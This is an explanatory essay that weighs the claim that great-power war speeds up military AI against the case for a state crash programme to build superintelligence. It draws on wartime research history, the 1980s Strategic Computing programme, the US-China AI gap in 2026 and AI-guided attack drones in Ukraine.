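# How great-power war could speed up military AI, and the case for a Manhattan-style project to build superintelligence

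## The three claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become part of the military rivalry between the United States and China. Armies buy AI for drones, command systems and defences against drones, while private companies build general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that write software and do a growing amount of research. Some American politicians and writers think the companies' efforts are not enough. They want the government to run a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, to reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work) before China does. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme much like this. Critics reply that it would provoke the contest its backers want to win.

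The argument contains three claims, which people often run together:

- The acceleration claim: a war between great powers, or the threat of one, would speed up military AI.
- The programme claim: a state should therefore run a crash programme to build superintelligence first.
- The race claim: such a programme would start a race with rival states, or worsen one that has already begun.

A great power is a state able to fight or deter any other. Today that mainly means the United States and China, with Russia.

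The acceleration claim is about cause and effect, so historical evidence bears on it directly. The programme claim is a recommendation, and it would not follow even if war had always sped up research, because a government may be able to speed up work that it should not. The recommendation also depends on superintelligence being within reach, obeying whoever builds it, and giving its first owner a lasting advantage. The race claim is a forecast of what other governments would do.

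A person can hold any one of the three claims and reject the other two. Take an officer who has followed the war in Ukraine, which has cut development cycles for AI-enabled weapons from years to months, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). She accepts the acceleration claim, but she may think superintelligence is too distant for any crash programme to reach, and she may expect Beijing to ignore an expensive American failure. A drone that finds its own target runs on narrow AI, which is software for one sort of job, and faster progress in narrow AI need not bring general AI any closer.

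A senator could accept the programme claim and reject the other two. He might doubt that war would speed up AI development, because fighting around Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips, and so prefer to build in peacetime. He might also believe that China is already going as fast as it can, so an American programme could not start or worsen a race.

Some defenders of the race claim oppose a programme. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race could end with a rival in front, with a war, or with AI that nobody controls, and that Washington should avoid provoking one. Someone who agrees with them could also reject the acceleration claim, as the senator does.

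The race claim can also support arguments for or against an American programme. The backers' best reason to begin would be that rivals are already racing, but they also have to count any response the programme would provoke from rivals as a drawback.

### The security dilemma

The race claim draws on the security dilemma, an old idea from the study of international relations. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, one government might open a secret AI laboratory because it fears that a rival will overtake it. The rival cannot see inside and has to plan for the worst, so it opens its own. The first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both now spend more and feel less secure, though neither wanted a contest.

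AI makes the problem harder than missiles did. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as one counts planes, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach quite different views of who is ahead. The stakes could also be larger. Some writers expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, meaning that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist or deter the owner. A state that believes this has reason to fear being even a few months behind.

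A race can also start without a security dilemma. If one side wants domination for its own sake, the other's restraint will not slow it down. The strength of the race claim as an argument against a state programme therefore depends on whether the United States and China are in a security dilemma or one of them seeks domination.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. Rendall and colleagues compare AGI with the most competent humans, whereas *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as a system about as intelligent as the median human. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance on most economically valuable work. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), that standard doesn't specify which tasks qualify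 or what "most" means. These differences explain much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Today's models already beat people at many tasks and fail at others, so a few authors hold that AGI has arrived, while many expect it within a decade.

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is well beyond that. *From AGI to ASI* uses the term for superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains, so a program that is superhuman only at chess or protein folding doesn't qualify.

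The distinction matters for the programme claim because the 2024 commission asked for a programme to acquire AGI, while the hope of lasting dominance rests mostly on superintelligence. AGI is supposed to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI. Better systems would do the research faster, which would yield still better systems sooner. Rendall and colleagues see early signs of this feedback loop in the work that coding agents now do for AI developers. They extend the idea to hardware, since AI could also help design better chips and make more of them.

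Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research and requires *w* times as much research as the one before. Then each generation takes *w*/2 times as long as its predecessor. If *w* is 1.5 and one generation takes a year, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven, so in theory infinitely many generations would fit into four years. If *w* is 3, each generation takes 50% longer than the last, and progress slows even though the researchers keep getting better. In practice, the fast case would hit limits at some point, because experiments take time and factories can make only so many chips.

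Experts tend to take the fast case seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The survey recorded only what experts expect, and sceptics answer that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

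### Compute, FLOP and training runs

Compute is the computing power that AI developers use to train and run their models. They often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual calculations such as a multiplication. FLOP is a measure of total work, unlike a chip's speed, which is given in operations per second.

Developers make a model in a training run, in which thousands of chips process a huge stock of text, code and other data for weeks or months. The chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performed a million billion of these operations a second would need about 665 years, and ten thousand such chips would need 24 days if none stood idle.

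More compute generally makes a model stronger, but the relation is loose. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. On those figures Kimi used about a ninetieth of the compute, yet it scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, and Kimi's developer had six more months of published methods and rival models to learn from. Even so, a later entrant can match an earlier one with a small fraction of the compute.

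A single giant training run also describes the work less well than it used to. After the long first phase, called pre-training, developers do post-training, in which they give the model tasks and reward good attempts. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026.

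### The White House's "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that for now the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in federal law. That legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including programs that suggest films.

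Researchers had used the word in its narrower sense for years, and *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described the plan as a rebranding of AI "with an existing term of art". Some bills in Congress still use the older sense. Five days before the order, Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill defines its target as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can destroy or disempower humanity. Under the White House's meaning, the ban would also cover the film suggestions.

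The official usage can suggest that a state programme to build superintelligence exists when there may be none. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In the administration's vocabulary the name only means an AI force, though it sounds like an effort to build superintelligence.

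Federal documents written since the order use "Super Intelligence" for AI of any strength, unless their text shows otherwise. The meaning may change again, because Trump gave his science adviser sixty days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can enact.

### Who builds the strongest AI in December 2026

Private American companies build the most capable AI models, and companies that do so are called frontier labs. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had come from the United States. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* places the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, behind OpenAI, Google and Meta as well.

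China's developers are companies too. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides them into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of them make their best models open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. This spreads Chinese models widely but earns little, and China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States also has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

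Most estimates put them six to nine months behind, though the figure depends on the measure. Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro this spring and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this open-weight model, which Zhipu released in June, roughly matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

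Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a much smaller gap. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found a Chinese model only 3 per cent behind the American leader on one public benchmark, with a score of 81.1 against 83.4, but a difference in points does not translate into months. CAISI's results show how much the choice of test can matter. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, which leaves almost no room for a gap to appear. On a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, the scores were 41.7 and 78.0. The private test is the better guide to the lead because no developer can have trained on its answers.

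Governments act mainly as customers, testers and regulators of this industry. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump credited the American lead to the industry's talent and to his refusal to burden it with regulation. The administration still has some power over what companies release. That same month, officials were debating how Anthropic should release two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls and outside audits. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence'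 executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

Washington does have its own large AI effort, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. But the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens by placing America in a "race for global technology dominance". Beijing also steers its companies. When the United States approved sales of one of Nvidia's best chips to China in January 2026, the Chinese government told AI firms to hold off buying it in order to protect the country's own chip makers.

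## What earlier wars and rivalries did for research

People who expect a war to speed up AI usually have the Second World War in mind. Between 1940 and 1945 the United States government funded research on a scale it had never tried before, and by the end of the war it had microwave radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb. But American factories became less efficient over the same years. Forty years later, partly out of fear of Japan, the Pentagon spent a billion dollars in peacetime on an unsuccessful attempt to build machine intelligence.

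### The wartime research office

Before 1940 the federal government paid for hardly any research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. In June 1940, as France was falling, the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed to President Roosevelt a committee of scientists to work on new weapons. Roosevelt approved it, and a year later he enlarged the committee into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine. Bush ran it throughout the war.

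The office's budget rose 23-fold in two years, from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million in 1942–43. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) puts its total spending at over $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars), across more than 2,500 contracts. That was ten to a hundred times what the whole federal government had been investing in research. Some of the wartime surge therefore reflected a very low starting point, and a country that already spends heavily on research should expect less from a similar rise in spending.

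Skilled people were scarcer than money. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, the office's work had involved 78 per cent of America's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists. One of its sections arranged draft deferments. The office also ranked its projects, with radar, fission and penicillin near the top, and used the ranking to allocate scientists and materials. A peacetime laboratory has to outbid other buyers for copper, but a wartime government can decide who gets it, or use a substitute that no company could afford. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed thousands of tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets of a uranium plant.

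When nobody knew which method would work, the office paid for several at once. Suppose a problem has five possible solutions, each with a 40 per cent chance of success and each taking a year to try. One laboratory trying one solution has a 40 per cent chance of an answer after a year. Five laboratories trying all of them have a 92 per cent chance, because the chance that every attempt fails is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. This costs five times as much, and the 92 per cent figure is optimistic, since the five methods might all fail for the same reason.

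The office also overlapped stages that normally follow one another. If research and building a factory each take two years, starting both at once saves up to two years, but the factory is wasted if the research fails.

Researchers worked closely with the people who would use their results. Army and Navy officers sat on the office's committees, and Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began when civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem from the field. When a device was ready, the office found a manufacturer to make enough for a trial. Scientists often went to the front with it, because soldiers who tested equipment on their own tended to misuse it or draw the wrong conclusions.

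This required a tolerance for risk that is hard to sustain in peacetime. The committees could review a project within a week, and contractors usually started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contract named a problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers. Several companies refused to sign at first because the government wanted to decide who would own their inventions, so the office let them take out the patents in return for a free licence for military use. The office kept the rights to fission research and to the work of the large university laboratories it had paid for.

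Some of the speed came from practices that would be illegal now, such as testing drugs on prisoners and people in institutions. Gross and Sampat also warn that much of the record comes from people who ran the office and had policies to promote. The office's divisions fought over projects, and the Naval Research Laboratory treated the new office as a competitor.

### Radar, penicillin and malaria

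Radar detects distant objects by bouncing radio waves off them. Physicists understood the principle well before the war, but equipment that worked at the shortest wavelengths was too primitive for military use. In the autumn of 1940, a British mission led by the scientist Sir Henry Tizard brought over the missing part, the cavity magnetron, a compact and powerful source of microwaves. That November the office opened a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), months before settling a contract with the university, and called it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose.

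The laboratory began with about 20 scientists and grew to nearly 4,000 people. By January 1941 it was testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings. The scientists had planned to hand working models to manufacturers, but few companies could make the parts, so company engineers came to MIT to learn and the researchers followed each design into the factory. The laboratory worked on over 100 different radar systems, and most of the progress came from improving on earlier versions. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar.

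Penicillin was an even older discovery. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and a team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain had purified penicillin around the time war broke out. They could not make enough to test it on people, so Florey went to the United States for help in 1941. The office's medical committee paid for research on making penicillin chemically. It also persuaded reluctant drug companies to grow the mould on a large scale at their own expense, and helped them get equipment and waivers from antitrust law.

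In 1942 drug companies were producing 40 million units of natural penicillin a month, enough for 40 patients at about a million units each. By June 1945 they were producing nearly 650 billion units a month, enough for about 650,000 patients, and the cost of 100,000 units had fallen from $20 to under $1. Attempts to synthesize penicillin chemically failed during the war, although some of the scientists had promised results in months. The attempts may even have slowed production of natural penicillin, because companies hesitated to build plants that a successful synthesis would make worthless.

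The search for a malaria drug, by contrast, produced its best result too late to matter in the war. When Japan seized Java in 1942, it cut off almost all of America's quinine, the standard treatment. The office had researchers test over 14,000 compounds on animals and 80 on humans. But the troops took atabrine, which the German company IG Farben had developed between the wars and American pharmacies had sold before 1941. Chloroquine, the best drug to come out of the search, became a major treatment after the war.

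### From fission to the bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more atoms, and physicists soon saw that this chain reaction might make a bomb. In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, both refugees from Hitler, urged Roosevelt to act, and he appointed a committee.

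Little happened for two years. Bush's organisation took over the committee in June 1940 and placed a few contracts that autumn to measure the basic properties of fission. Its leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military use. They consulted a panel of outside physicists, who recommended a "strongly intensified effort" but expected useful results to take years. Spending tripled but was still only a few hundred thousand dollars.

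Meanwhile, the physics became more convincing. In Birmingham in 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, rather than the tonnes others had assumed. Their figure was too low, but it suggested that industry could produce enough for a bomb, and by the summer of 1941 a British committee had concluded that one was feasible. Bush took the case to Roosevelt that October and admitted that nobody knew whether uranium could be separated on a large scale. Roosevelt told him to go ahead and, after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December, urged him to "press as fast as possible".

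An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. In May 1942 the scientists had three ways of separating the uranium and two reactor designs, and they proposed building pilot plants for all five before they had proved any. On 2 December 1942 a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. At the rate it ran, the reactor would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, so most of the remaining problem was industrial.

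By the spring of 1943 the programme had dropped one of the separation methods, and it gave up one of the reactor designs soon afterwards. On 1 May the office handed its fission work to the Army's Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. By then it had spent $19 million on fission, less than the $28 million it had spent on radar. The Army built separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, reactors at Hanford in Washington State and a weapon design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. No separation method was good enough alone, so Oak Ridge ran them in series, each enriching the output of the one before.

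The largest scientific surprise came in 1944, when Los Alamos found that plutonium from the reactors gave off so many stray neutrons that a simple design, in which a gun fires one piece of plutonium into another, would have fizzled. The laboratory reorganised itself around a much harder design that crushes a ball of plutonium with explosives. It tested the new design in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and within four weeks the United States had dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

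Fission was discovered about nine months before the war started. Szilard and Einstein warned of a German bomb in 1939, but their warning led only to small contracts until the calculations looked sound. Germany gave up its own serious attempt in 1942. The war explains the scale of the effort from 1942, because a peacetime government would have struggled to pay for several unproven production routes at once, largely in secret from Congress. Without the war, the bomb would probably have come years later, from a slower and more orderly programme.

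Fighting is not strictly necessary for a crash programme to succeed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, both in peacetime, though they already knew that a bomb could be built. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, backed several Covid-19 vaccines at once and paid for factories before the trials had finished, as the Manhattan Project had done with its plants. Gross and Sampat judge that it largely succeeded, and they note that the pandemic's many other problems, such as testing and treatment, received no comparable effort.

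### What lasted after the war

The research office closed soon after the war, but its spending affected where and what Americans invented for decades. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, compiled the office's contracts from the archives and traced 3,137 patented inventions to its funding. They then divided the country into clusters, each pairing a county with a field of technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard. For each cluster, they compared the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that the office had funded with the number of patents filed there every year from 1930 to 1970.

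Their equation is, in simplified form:

ln *P* = β × ln *S* + a constant for the cluster + a constant for the year

Here *P* is the number of patents, *S* is the office's share, and β takes a different value each year. The two constants remove permanent differences between clusters and changes that affected the whole country. β was roughly flat until 1940, which suggests that the office had not simply chosen places that were already pulling ahead. It jumped during the war, fell back a little afterwards and then rose until at least 1970.

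Clusters where the office's share was twice as large filed about 20 per cent more patents by 1960, relative to their pre-war level, and 30 per cent more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were filing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters the office had never funded. Neither later federal money nor the wartime inventors' own patents account for the growth. New companies and inventors seem to have gathered where the work had been done, and then attracted others.

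Gross and Sampat also compared American patents with those of Britain and France. By 1970, patenting in the quarter of fields with the most wartime funding had grown over 50 per cent more in the United States than abroad. This is good evidence that the war shifted American invention towards certain fields, above all electronics and communications, but weaker evidence that it increased the total. An engineer who moved to Middlesex County might have invented something else in Ohio, and Gross and Sampat accept that their method cannot separate a shift in invention from an overall increase.

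Secrecy, by contrast, tended to hold research back. From 1940 the patent office could order an inventor to keep an application secret. In fields such as radar, atomic energy and cryptography, the orders covered more than half of applications at the height of the war, and sometimes 90 per cent. Gross's work, summarised in *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), found that companies that did not supply the government moved out of the affected fields, and that fewer people built on the hidden inventions. The orders did keep the technology out of public view, as the government intended.

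### Why factories became less efficient

The economic historian Alexander Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945. Total factor productivity is the output a factory gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so at that rate factories were getting almost a fifth less out of the same inputs by the end of the war. Field disputes the larger lesson of popular histories, which describe shipyards and aircraft plants learning to build faster every month.

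Field has more confidence in a longer comparison, from 1941 to 1948, because both years were close to peacetime conditions and prices were meaningful. Productivity fell by 1.4 per cent a year over that period. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), Field calculates this by giving capital a weight of 0.3 and labour a weight of 0.7. Capital in manufacturing grew by 6.75 per cent a year, which by itself should have raised output by 2.0 per cent a year. After allowing for labour, output grew by only about 0.6 per cent a year, and the 1.4-point difference is the fall in productivity. During the Depression, from 1929 to 1941, productivity had risen by 3.05 per cent a year.

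During the Second World War, American factories had to switch from familiar products to unfamiliar ones, then switch back a few years later. Japan cut off natural rubber, German submarines interrupted oil shipments to the East Coast, and managers hoarded materials and stopped production when parts ran out. Much of what workers learned was useful only for making tanks and bombers.

The cost of each bomber or ship did fall as more were built, but Field's example shows how switching to a new model could outweigh those savings. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the B-24 that preceded it, though each became cheaper during production. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, a plant that switched lost nothing, but if it was worth only two, the plant's output per dollar fell by a third despite the gains from experience. No one can settle how many B-24s a B-29 was worth, because the government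 was the only buyer. Wartime statisticians avoided the question by assuming that munitions prices had not changed.

That uncertainty weakens the 5.1 per cent figure, since munitions made up about 40 per cent of manufacturing in 1944, and Field concedes that his year-by-year wartime numbers are less reliable. The 1941–48 result largely avoids the problem. It may still make the war look worse for know-how than it was, because Field counts government-owned plants as capital, and many were designed for war work. The economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical of the whole finding.

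In his reply to a 2025 symposium on his book, Field wrote that most contributors accepted the wartime decline in productivity. Vincent Geloso added supporting data from Canada. Peter Meyer pointed out that inputs are hard to measure because wartime factories hired many inexperienced workers. Field replied that many of these workers were women, who were often better at small-parts assembly, and that experienced men lost much of their advantage when the products changed. David Mitch suggested that the war had permanently raised military spending, which Field considers more a political effect than an economic one.

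Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, accepted Field's numbers but proposed a benefit they don't measure. Success in the war may have made engineers more confident and managers more willing to pay for research. His example was his father, a rubber chemist who advised the War Production Board and filed 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 from 1946 to 1960. None of the later patents seemed to rely on anything specific his father had learned in wartime, which fits Field's view, and Rockoff thinks the growth of his father's employer explains most of the rise. Field says the effect is hard to evaluate, and that American confidence after 1945 may also have led to disasters like Vietnam.

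### Old science and new discoveries

Most wartime research successes relied on discoveries made before the war, including those of Fleming, Hahn and the German chemists behind atabrine. James Conant, the chemist and Harvard president who was Bush's deputy, thought basic research should be done before a crisis, and the office mostly funded applied work. With over three-quarters of the leading physicists on military projects, unhurried work must have suffered. *Economics of the Second World War*, the introduction to the symposium, reports Field's view that the war interrupted the 1930s' advances in innovation and human capital.

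Fission is the main exception. Chemists at Berkeley identified plutonium only in early 1941, and the office paid for fundamental measurements of fission because the possible benefit was so large. The war also left tools that made later discoveries possible. Edward Purcell and two other veterans of the Radiation Laboratory used skills they had acquired on radar to detect nuclear magnetic resonance in December 1945. MRI scanners now depend on the effect.

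The wartime record supports a limited version of the acceleration claim. Urgency shortened the time from a known principle to a working device, sometimes by many years, but it produced few new principles while the fighting lasted and did not make the wider economy more efficient. Those limits would matter to a government that hoped a race would also bring the broad economic benefits of AI, though not to one that only wanted a particular weapon.

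### Strategic Computing, 1983–93

In the early 1980s the United States had a chance to try something similar without a war. President Reagan was increasing military spending to counter the Soviet Union. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers that could reason and translate, and many in Congress found that more alarming than the Soviet threat. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for large advances. These conditions led DARPA to start a programme called Strategic Computing.

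Roland and Shiman (2002) based *Strategic Computing*, their history of the DARPA program of that name, on interviews and the records DARPA let them see. The program aimed to develop better chips, use them to build better computers, and run better AI on those computers. The AI would then go into three military products: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic co-pilot for the Air Force and battle-planning software for the Navy. The ultimate goal was machine intelligence that the military could apply to almost any problem. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the program between 1983 and 1993. After inflation, that is roughly a quarter of what the wartime research office spent in about half as many years.

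The plan depended heavily on expert systems, programs that reason with rules written by human specialists. A medical rule might be that a patient with certain symptoms and a certain blood result probably has a certain infection. Existing systems had around 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The plan called for systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second.

The programme delivered the computers but not the expert systems. Researchers could not finish writing down what a human expert knows, and the programs broke down as the number of rules grew. Computer vision also fell short, so the vehicle could not do what had been promised, and DARPA cancelled both it and the co-pilot. Speech recognition did meet its targets, and by 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy. The Navy got two useful planning programs,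 and DART, a tool for scheduling military transport, helped move American forces in the Gulf War of 1991. People involved said that DART alone repaid everything the programme had spent on AI.

The programme's management was also a problem. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose an overall scheme on it. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 fell heavily on the programme because Reagan had protected his missile defence project from them. Stephen Squires, its longest-serving manager, increasingly pursued faster computers for their own sake, and DARPA moved its effort into a government-wide programme for scientific computing. DARPA funded Thinking Machines, a company that built parallel computers with thousands of processors working at once. About 90 per cent of the company's machines went to federal agencies or military contractors, according to *Computer technology*, John Alic's review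 of the history in Issues in Science and Technology. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

America's lead over Japan in AI grew over the decade, but Strategic Computing was only partly responsible. Private companies did much of the work, and Japan's Fifth Generation project had pursued a mistaken approach. Congress had funded Strategic Computing out of fear of Japanese competition, which was less of a threat than it had seemed.

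Roland and Shiman blame the plan itself. Engineers can plan a project such as the Moon landings because they have all the components in hand or within reach, but no plan can connect components that nobody has invented. *ARPA and SCI*, a long review of their book, puts more of the blame on timing. Expert systems were a dead end whoever managed them, and the vision programs of the 1980s lacked the computing power to handle an ordinary road. Money could not remove either obstacle in ten years. The review also credits the programme with funding forerunners of the cars in DARPA's robot races of the 2000s, which helped to launch today's driverless taxis.

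Alic thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, because its aims kept changing and its results might take decades to appear. That is a fair judgement of a research budget, but a government racing a rival gains almost nothing from benefits that arrive twenty years later and reach every country at once.

### Which case AI resembles

Advocates of a state programme usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, and the comparison fits in some ways. AI developers have a method that works, improve it largely by building at enormous scale, and have several promising variations to try in parallel. In this respect they are in a much better position than DARPA was in 1983, when fast computers were on the way but DARPA had no software that could use them.

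The Manhattan Project had a clearer target than a superintelligence programme would. By 1942 physicists could estimate how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and one explosion in the desert would show whether they had succeeded. No theory predicts how much compute superintelligence requires, and Kimi K2.5 shows how loosely compute is tied to ability. If today's methods can reach superintelligence, the programme would resemble fission research in 1942, but if it needs a discovery that nobody has made, it would be more like Strategic Computing, whose managers also thought the main pieces were ready.

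Today's AI most resembles radar. It already works and has many different users, private companies make most of it, and it improves through a long run of versions. The history of radar also suggests that, in a war, engineers working on military AI would move closer to the front and respond to soldiers' complaints with new versions more quickly. But the race for radar had no end point, and the United States did not win the war by being first to a final model.

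The wartime methods would also add less now, because AI companies already have plenty of money and capable staff and compete on several approaches at once. In 1940 Bush had to create most of that from nothing.

AI could do the research that improves it, which no technology in these earlier cases could do. Radar sets could not design better radar sets, and the Manhattan Project's reactors could not do physics research. In an intelligence explosion, a head start in AI could therefore grow in a way that a head start in these technologies never did.

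## What present wars do for military AI

The war in Ukraine has recreated some of the conditions that sped up the development of radar in the 1940s. Engineers work close to the front, soldiers tell them what failed, and the enemy copies new hardware within weeks. One result is software that steers a small attack drone through the last part of its flight. Ukraine bought its first large batch in 2024. By the summer of 2026, Ukrainian forces were launching one type of drone more than 3,000 times a month, and the software guided most of its strikes.

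### Steering the last few hundred metres

Soldiers fly most small attack drones by watching live video from an onboard camera, hence the name first-person-view (FPV) drones. Many fail just before the strike. Russian units surround valuable equipment with jammers that drown out the radio link within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late, by which time a moving lorry has gone. Front-line operators said most cheap FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

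Jamming the radio link does not stop a drone if the pilot chooses the target before the drone reaches the jammer and the drone then steers itself. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for this, a camera and small computer board that together cost $50 to $100. The pilot finds a lorry on the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around it. One algorithm then follows the lorry from frame to frame while another operates the flight controls, and a neural network keeps updating the lorry's outline as it moves.

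In 2014 the American drone maker Skydio developed software that let consumer drones follow athletes. But in 2022 no product could recognise Russian military equipment in drone footage, because nobody had collected and labelled enough pictures of it. Ukrainian volunteers, who later became the Avengers team at the Ministry of Defence, started with video from fixed cameras along main roads. After the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, few vehicles used those roads, and the software became much less useful.

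The team switched to drone footage, wrote common rules for labelling it and built what it called a universal military dataset. It set aside difficult pictures for testing, such as the same tank in other colours, hidden in bushes or behind an anti-drone net. It found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one. Drone makers can now ask for footage that matches their camera and flying height, and train their software on it inside the ministry's protected system. Developers have to keep retraining their software because the Russians keep changing their decoys and camouflage.

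CSIS reports that guidance of this kind raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit needs on average nearly seven drones per hit at a 15 per cent success rate, and 1.3 at 75 per cent. If a plain drone cost $500 and the guidance module added $100, the price of a hit would fall from about $3,300 to $800. The success rates come from Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the product. They count a drone as successful if it lands within a reasonable distance of the target, so a success may include reaching a tank without striking the weak spot that would destroy it.

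Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). The military probably fell well short of that. Drones that people steered all the way to the target still caused most casualties at the start of 2026, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*. If AI-guided drones hit four times as often as those steered by people, and hits of both kinds cause similar casualties, AI-guided drones made up less than a fifth of those in use.

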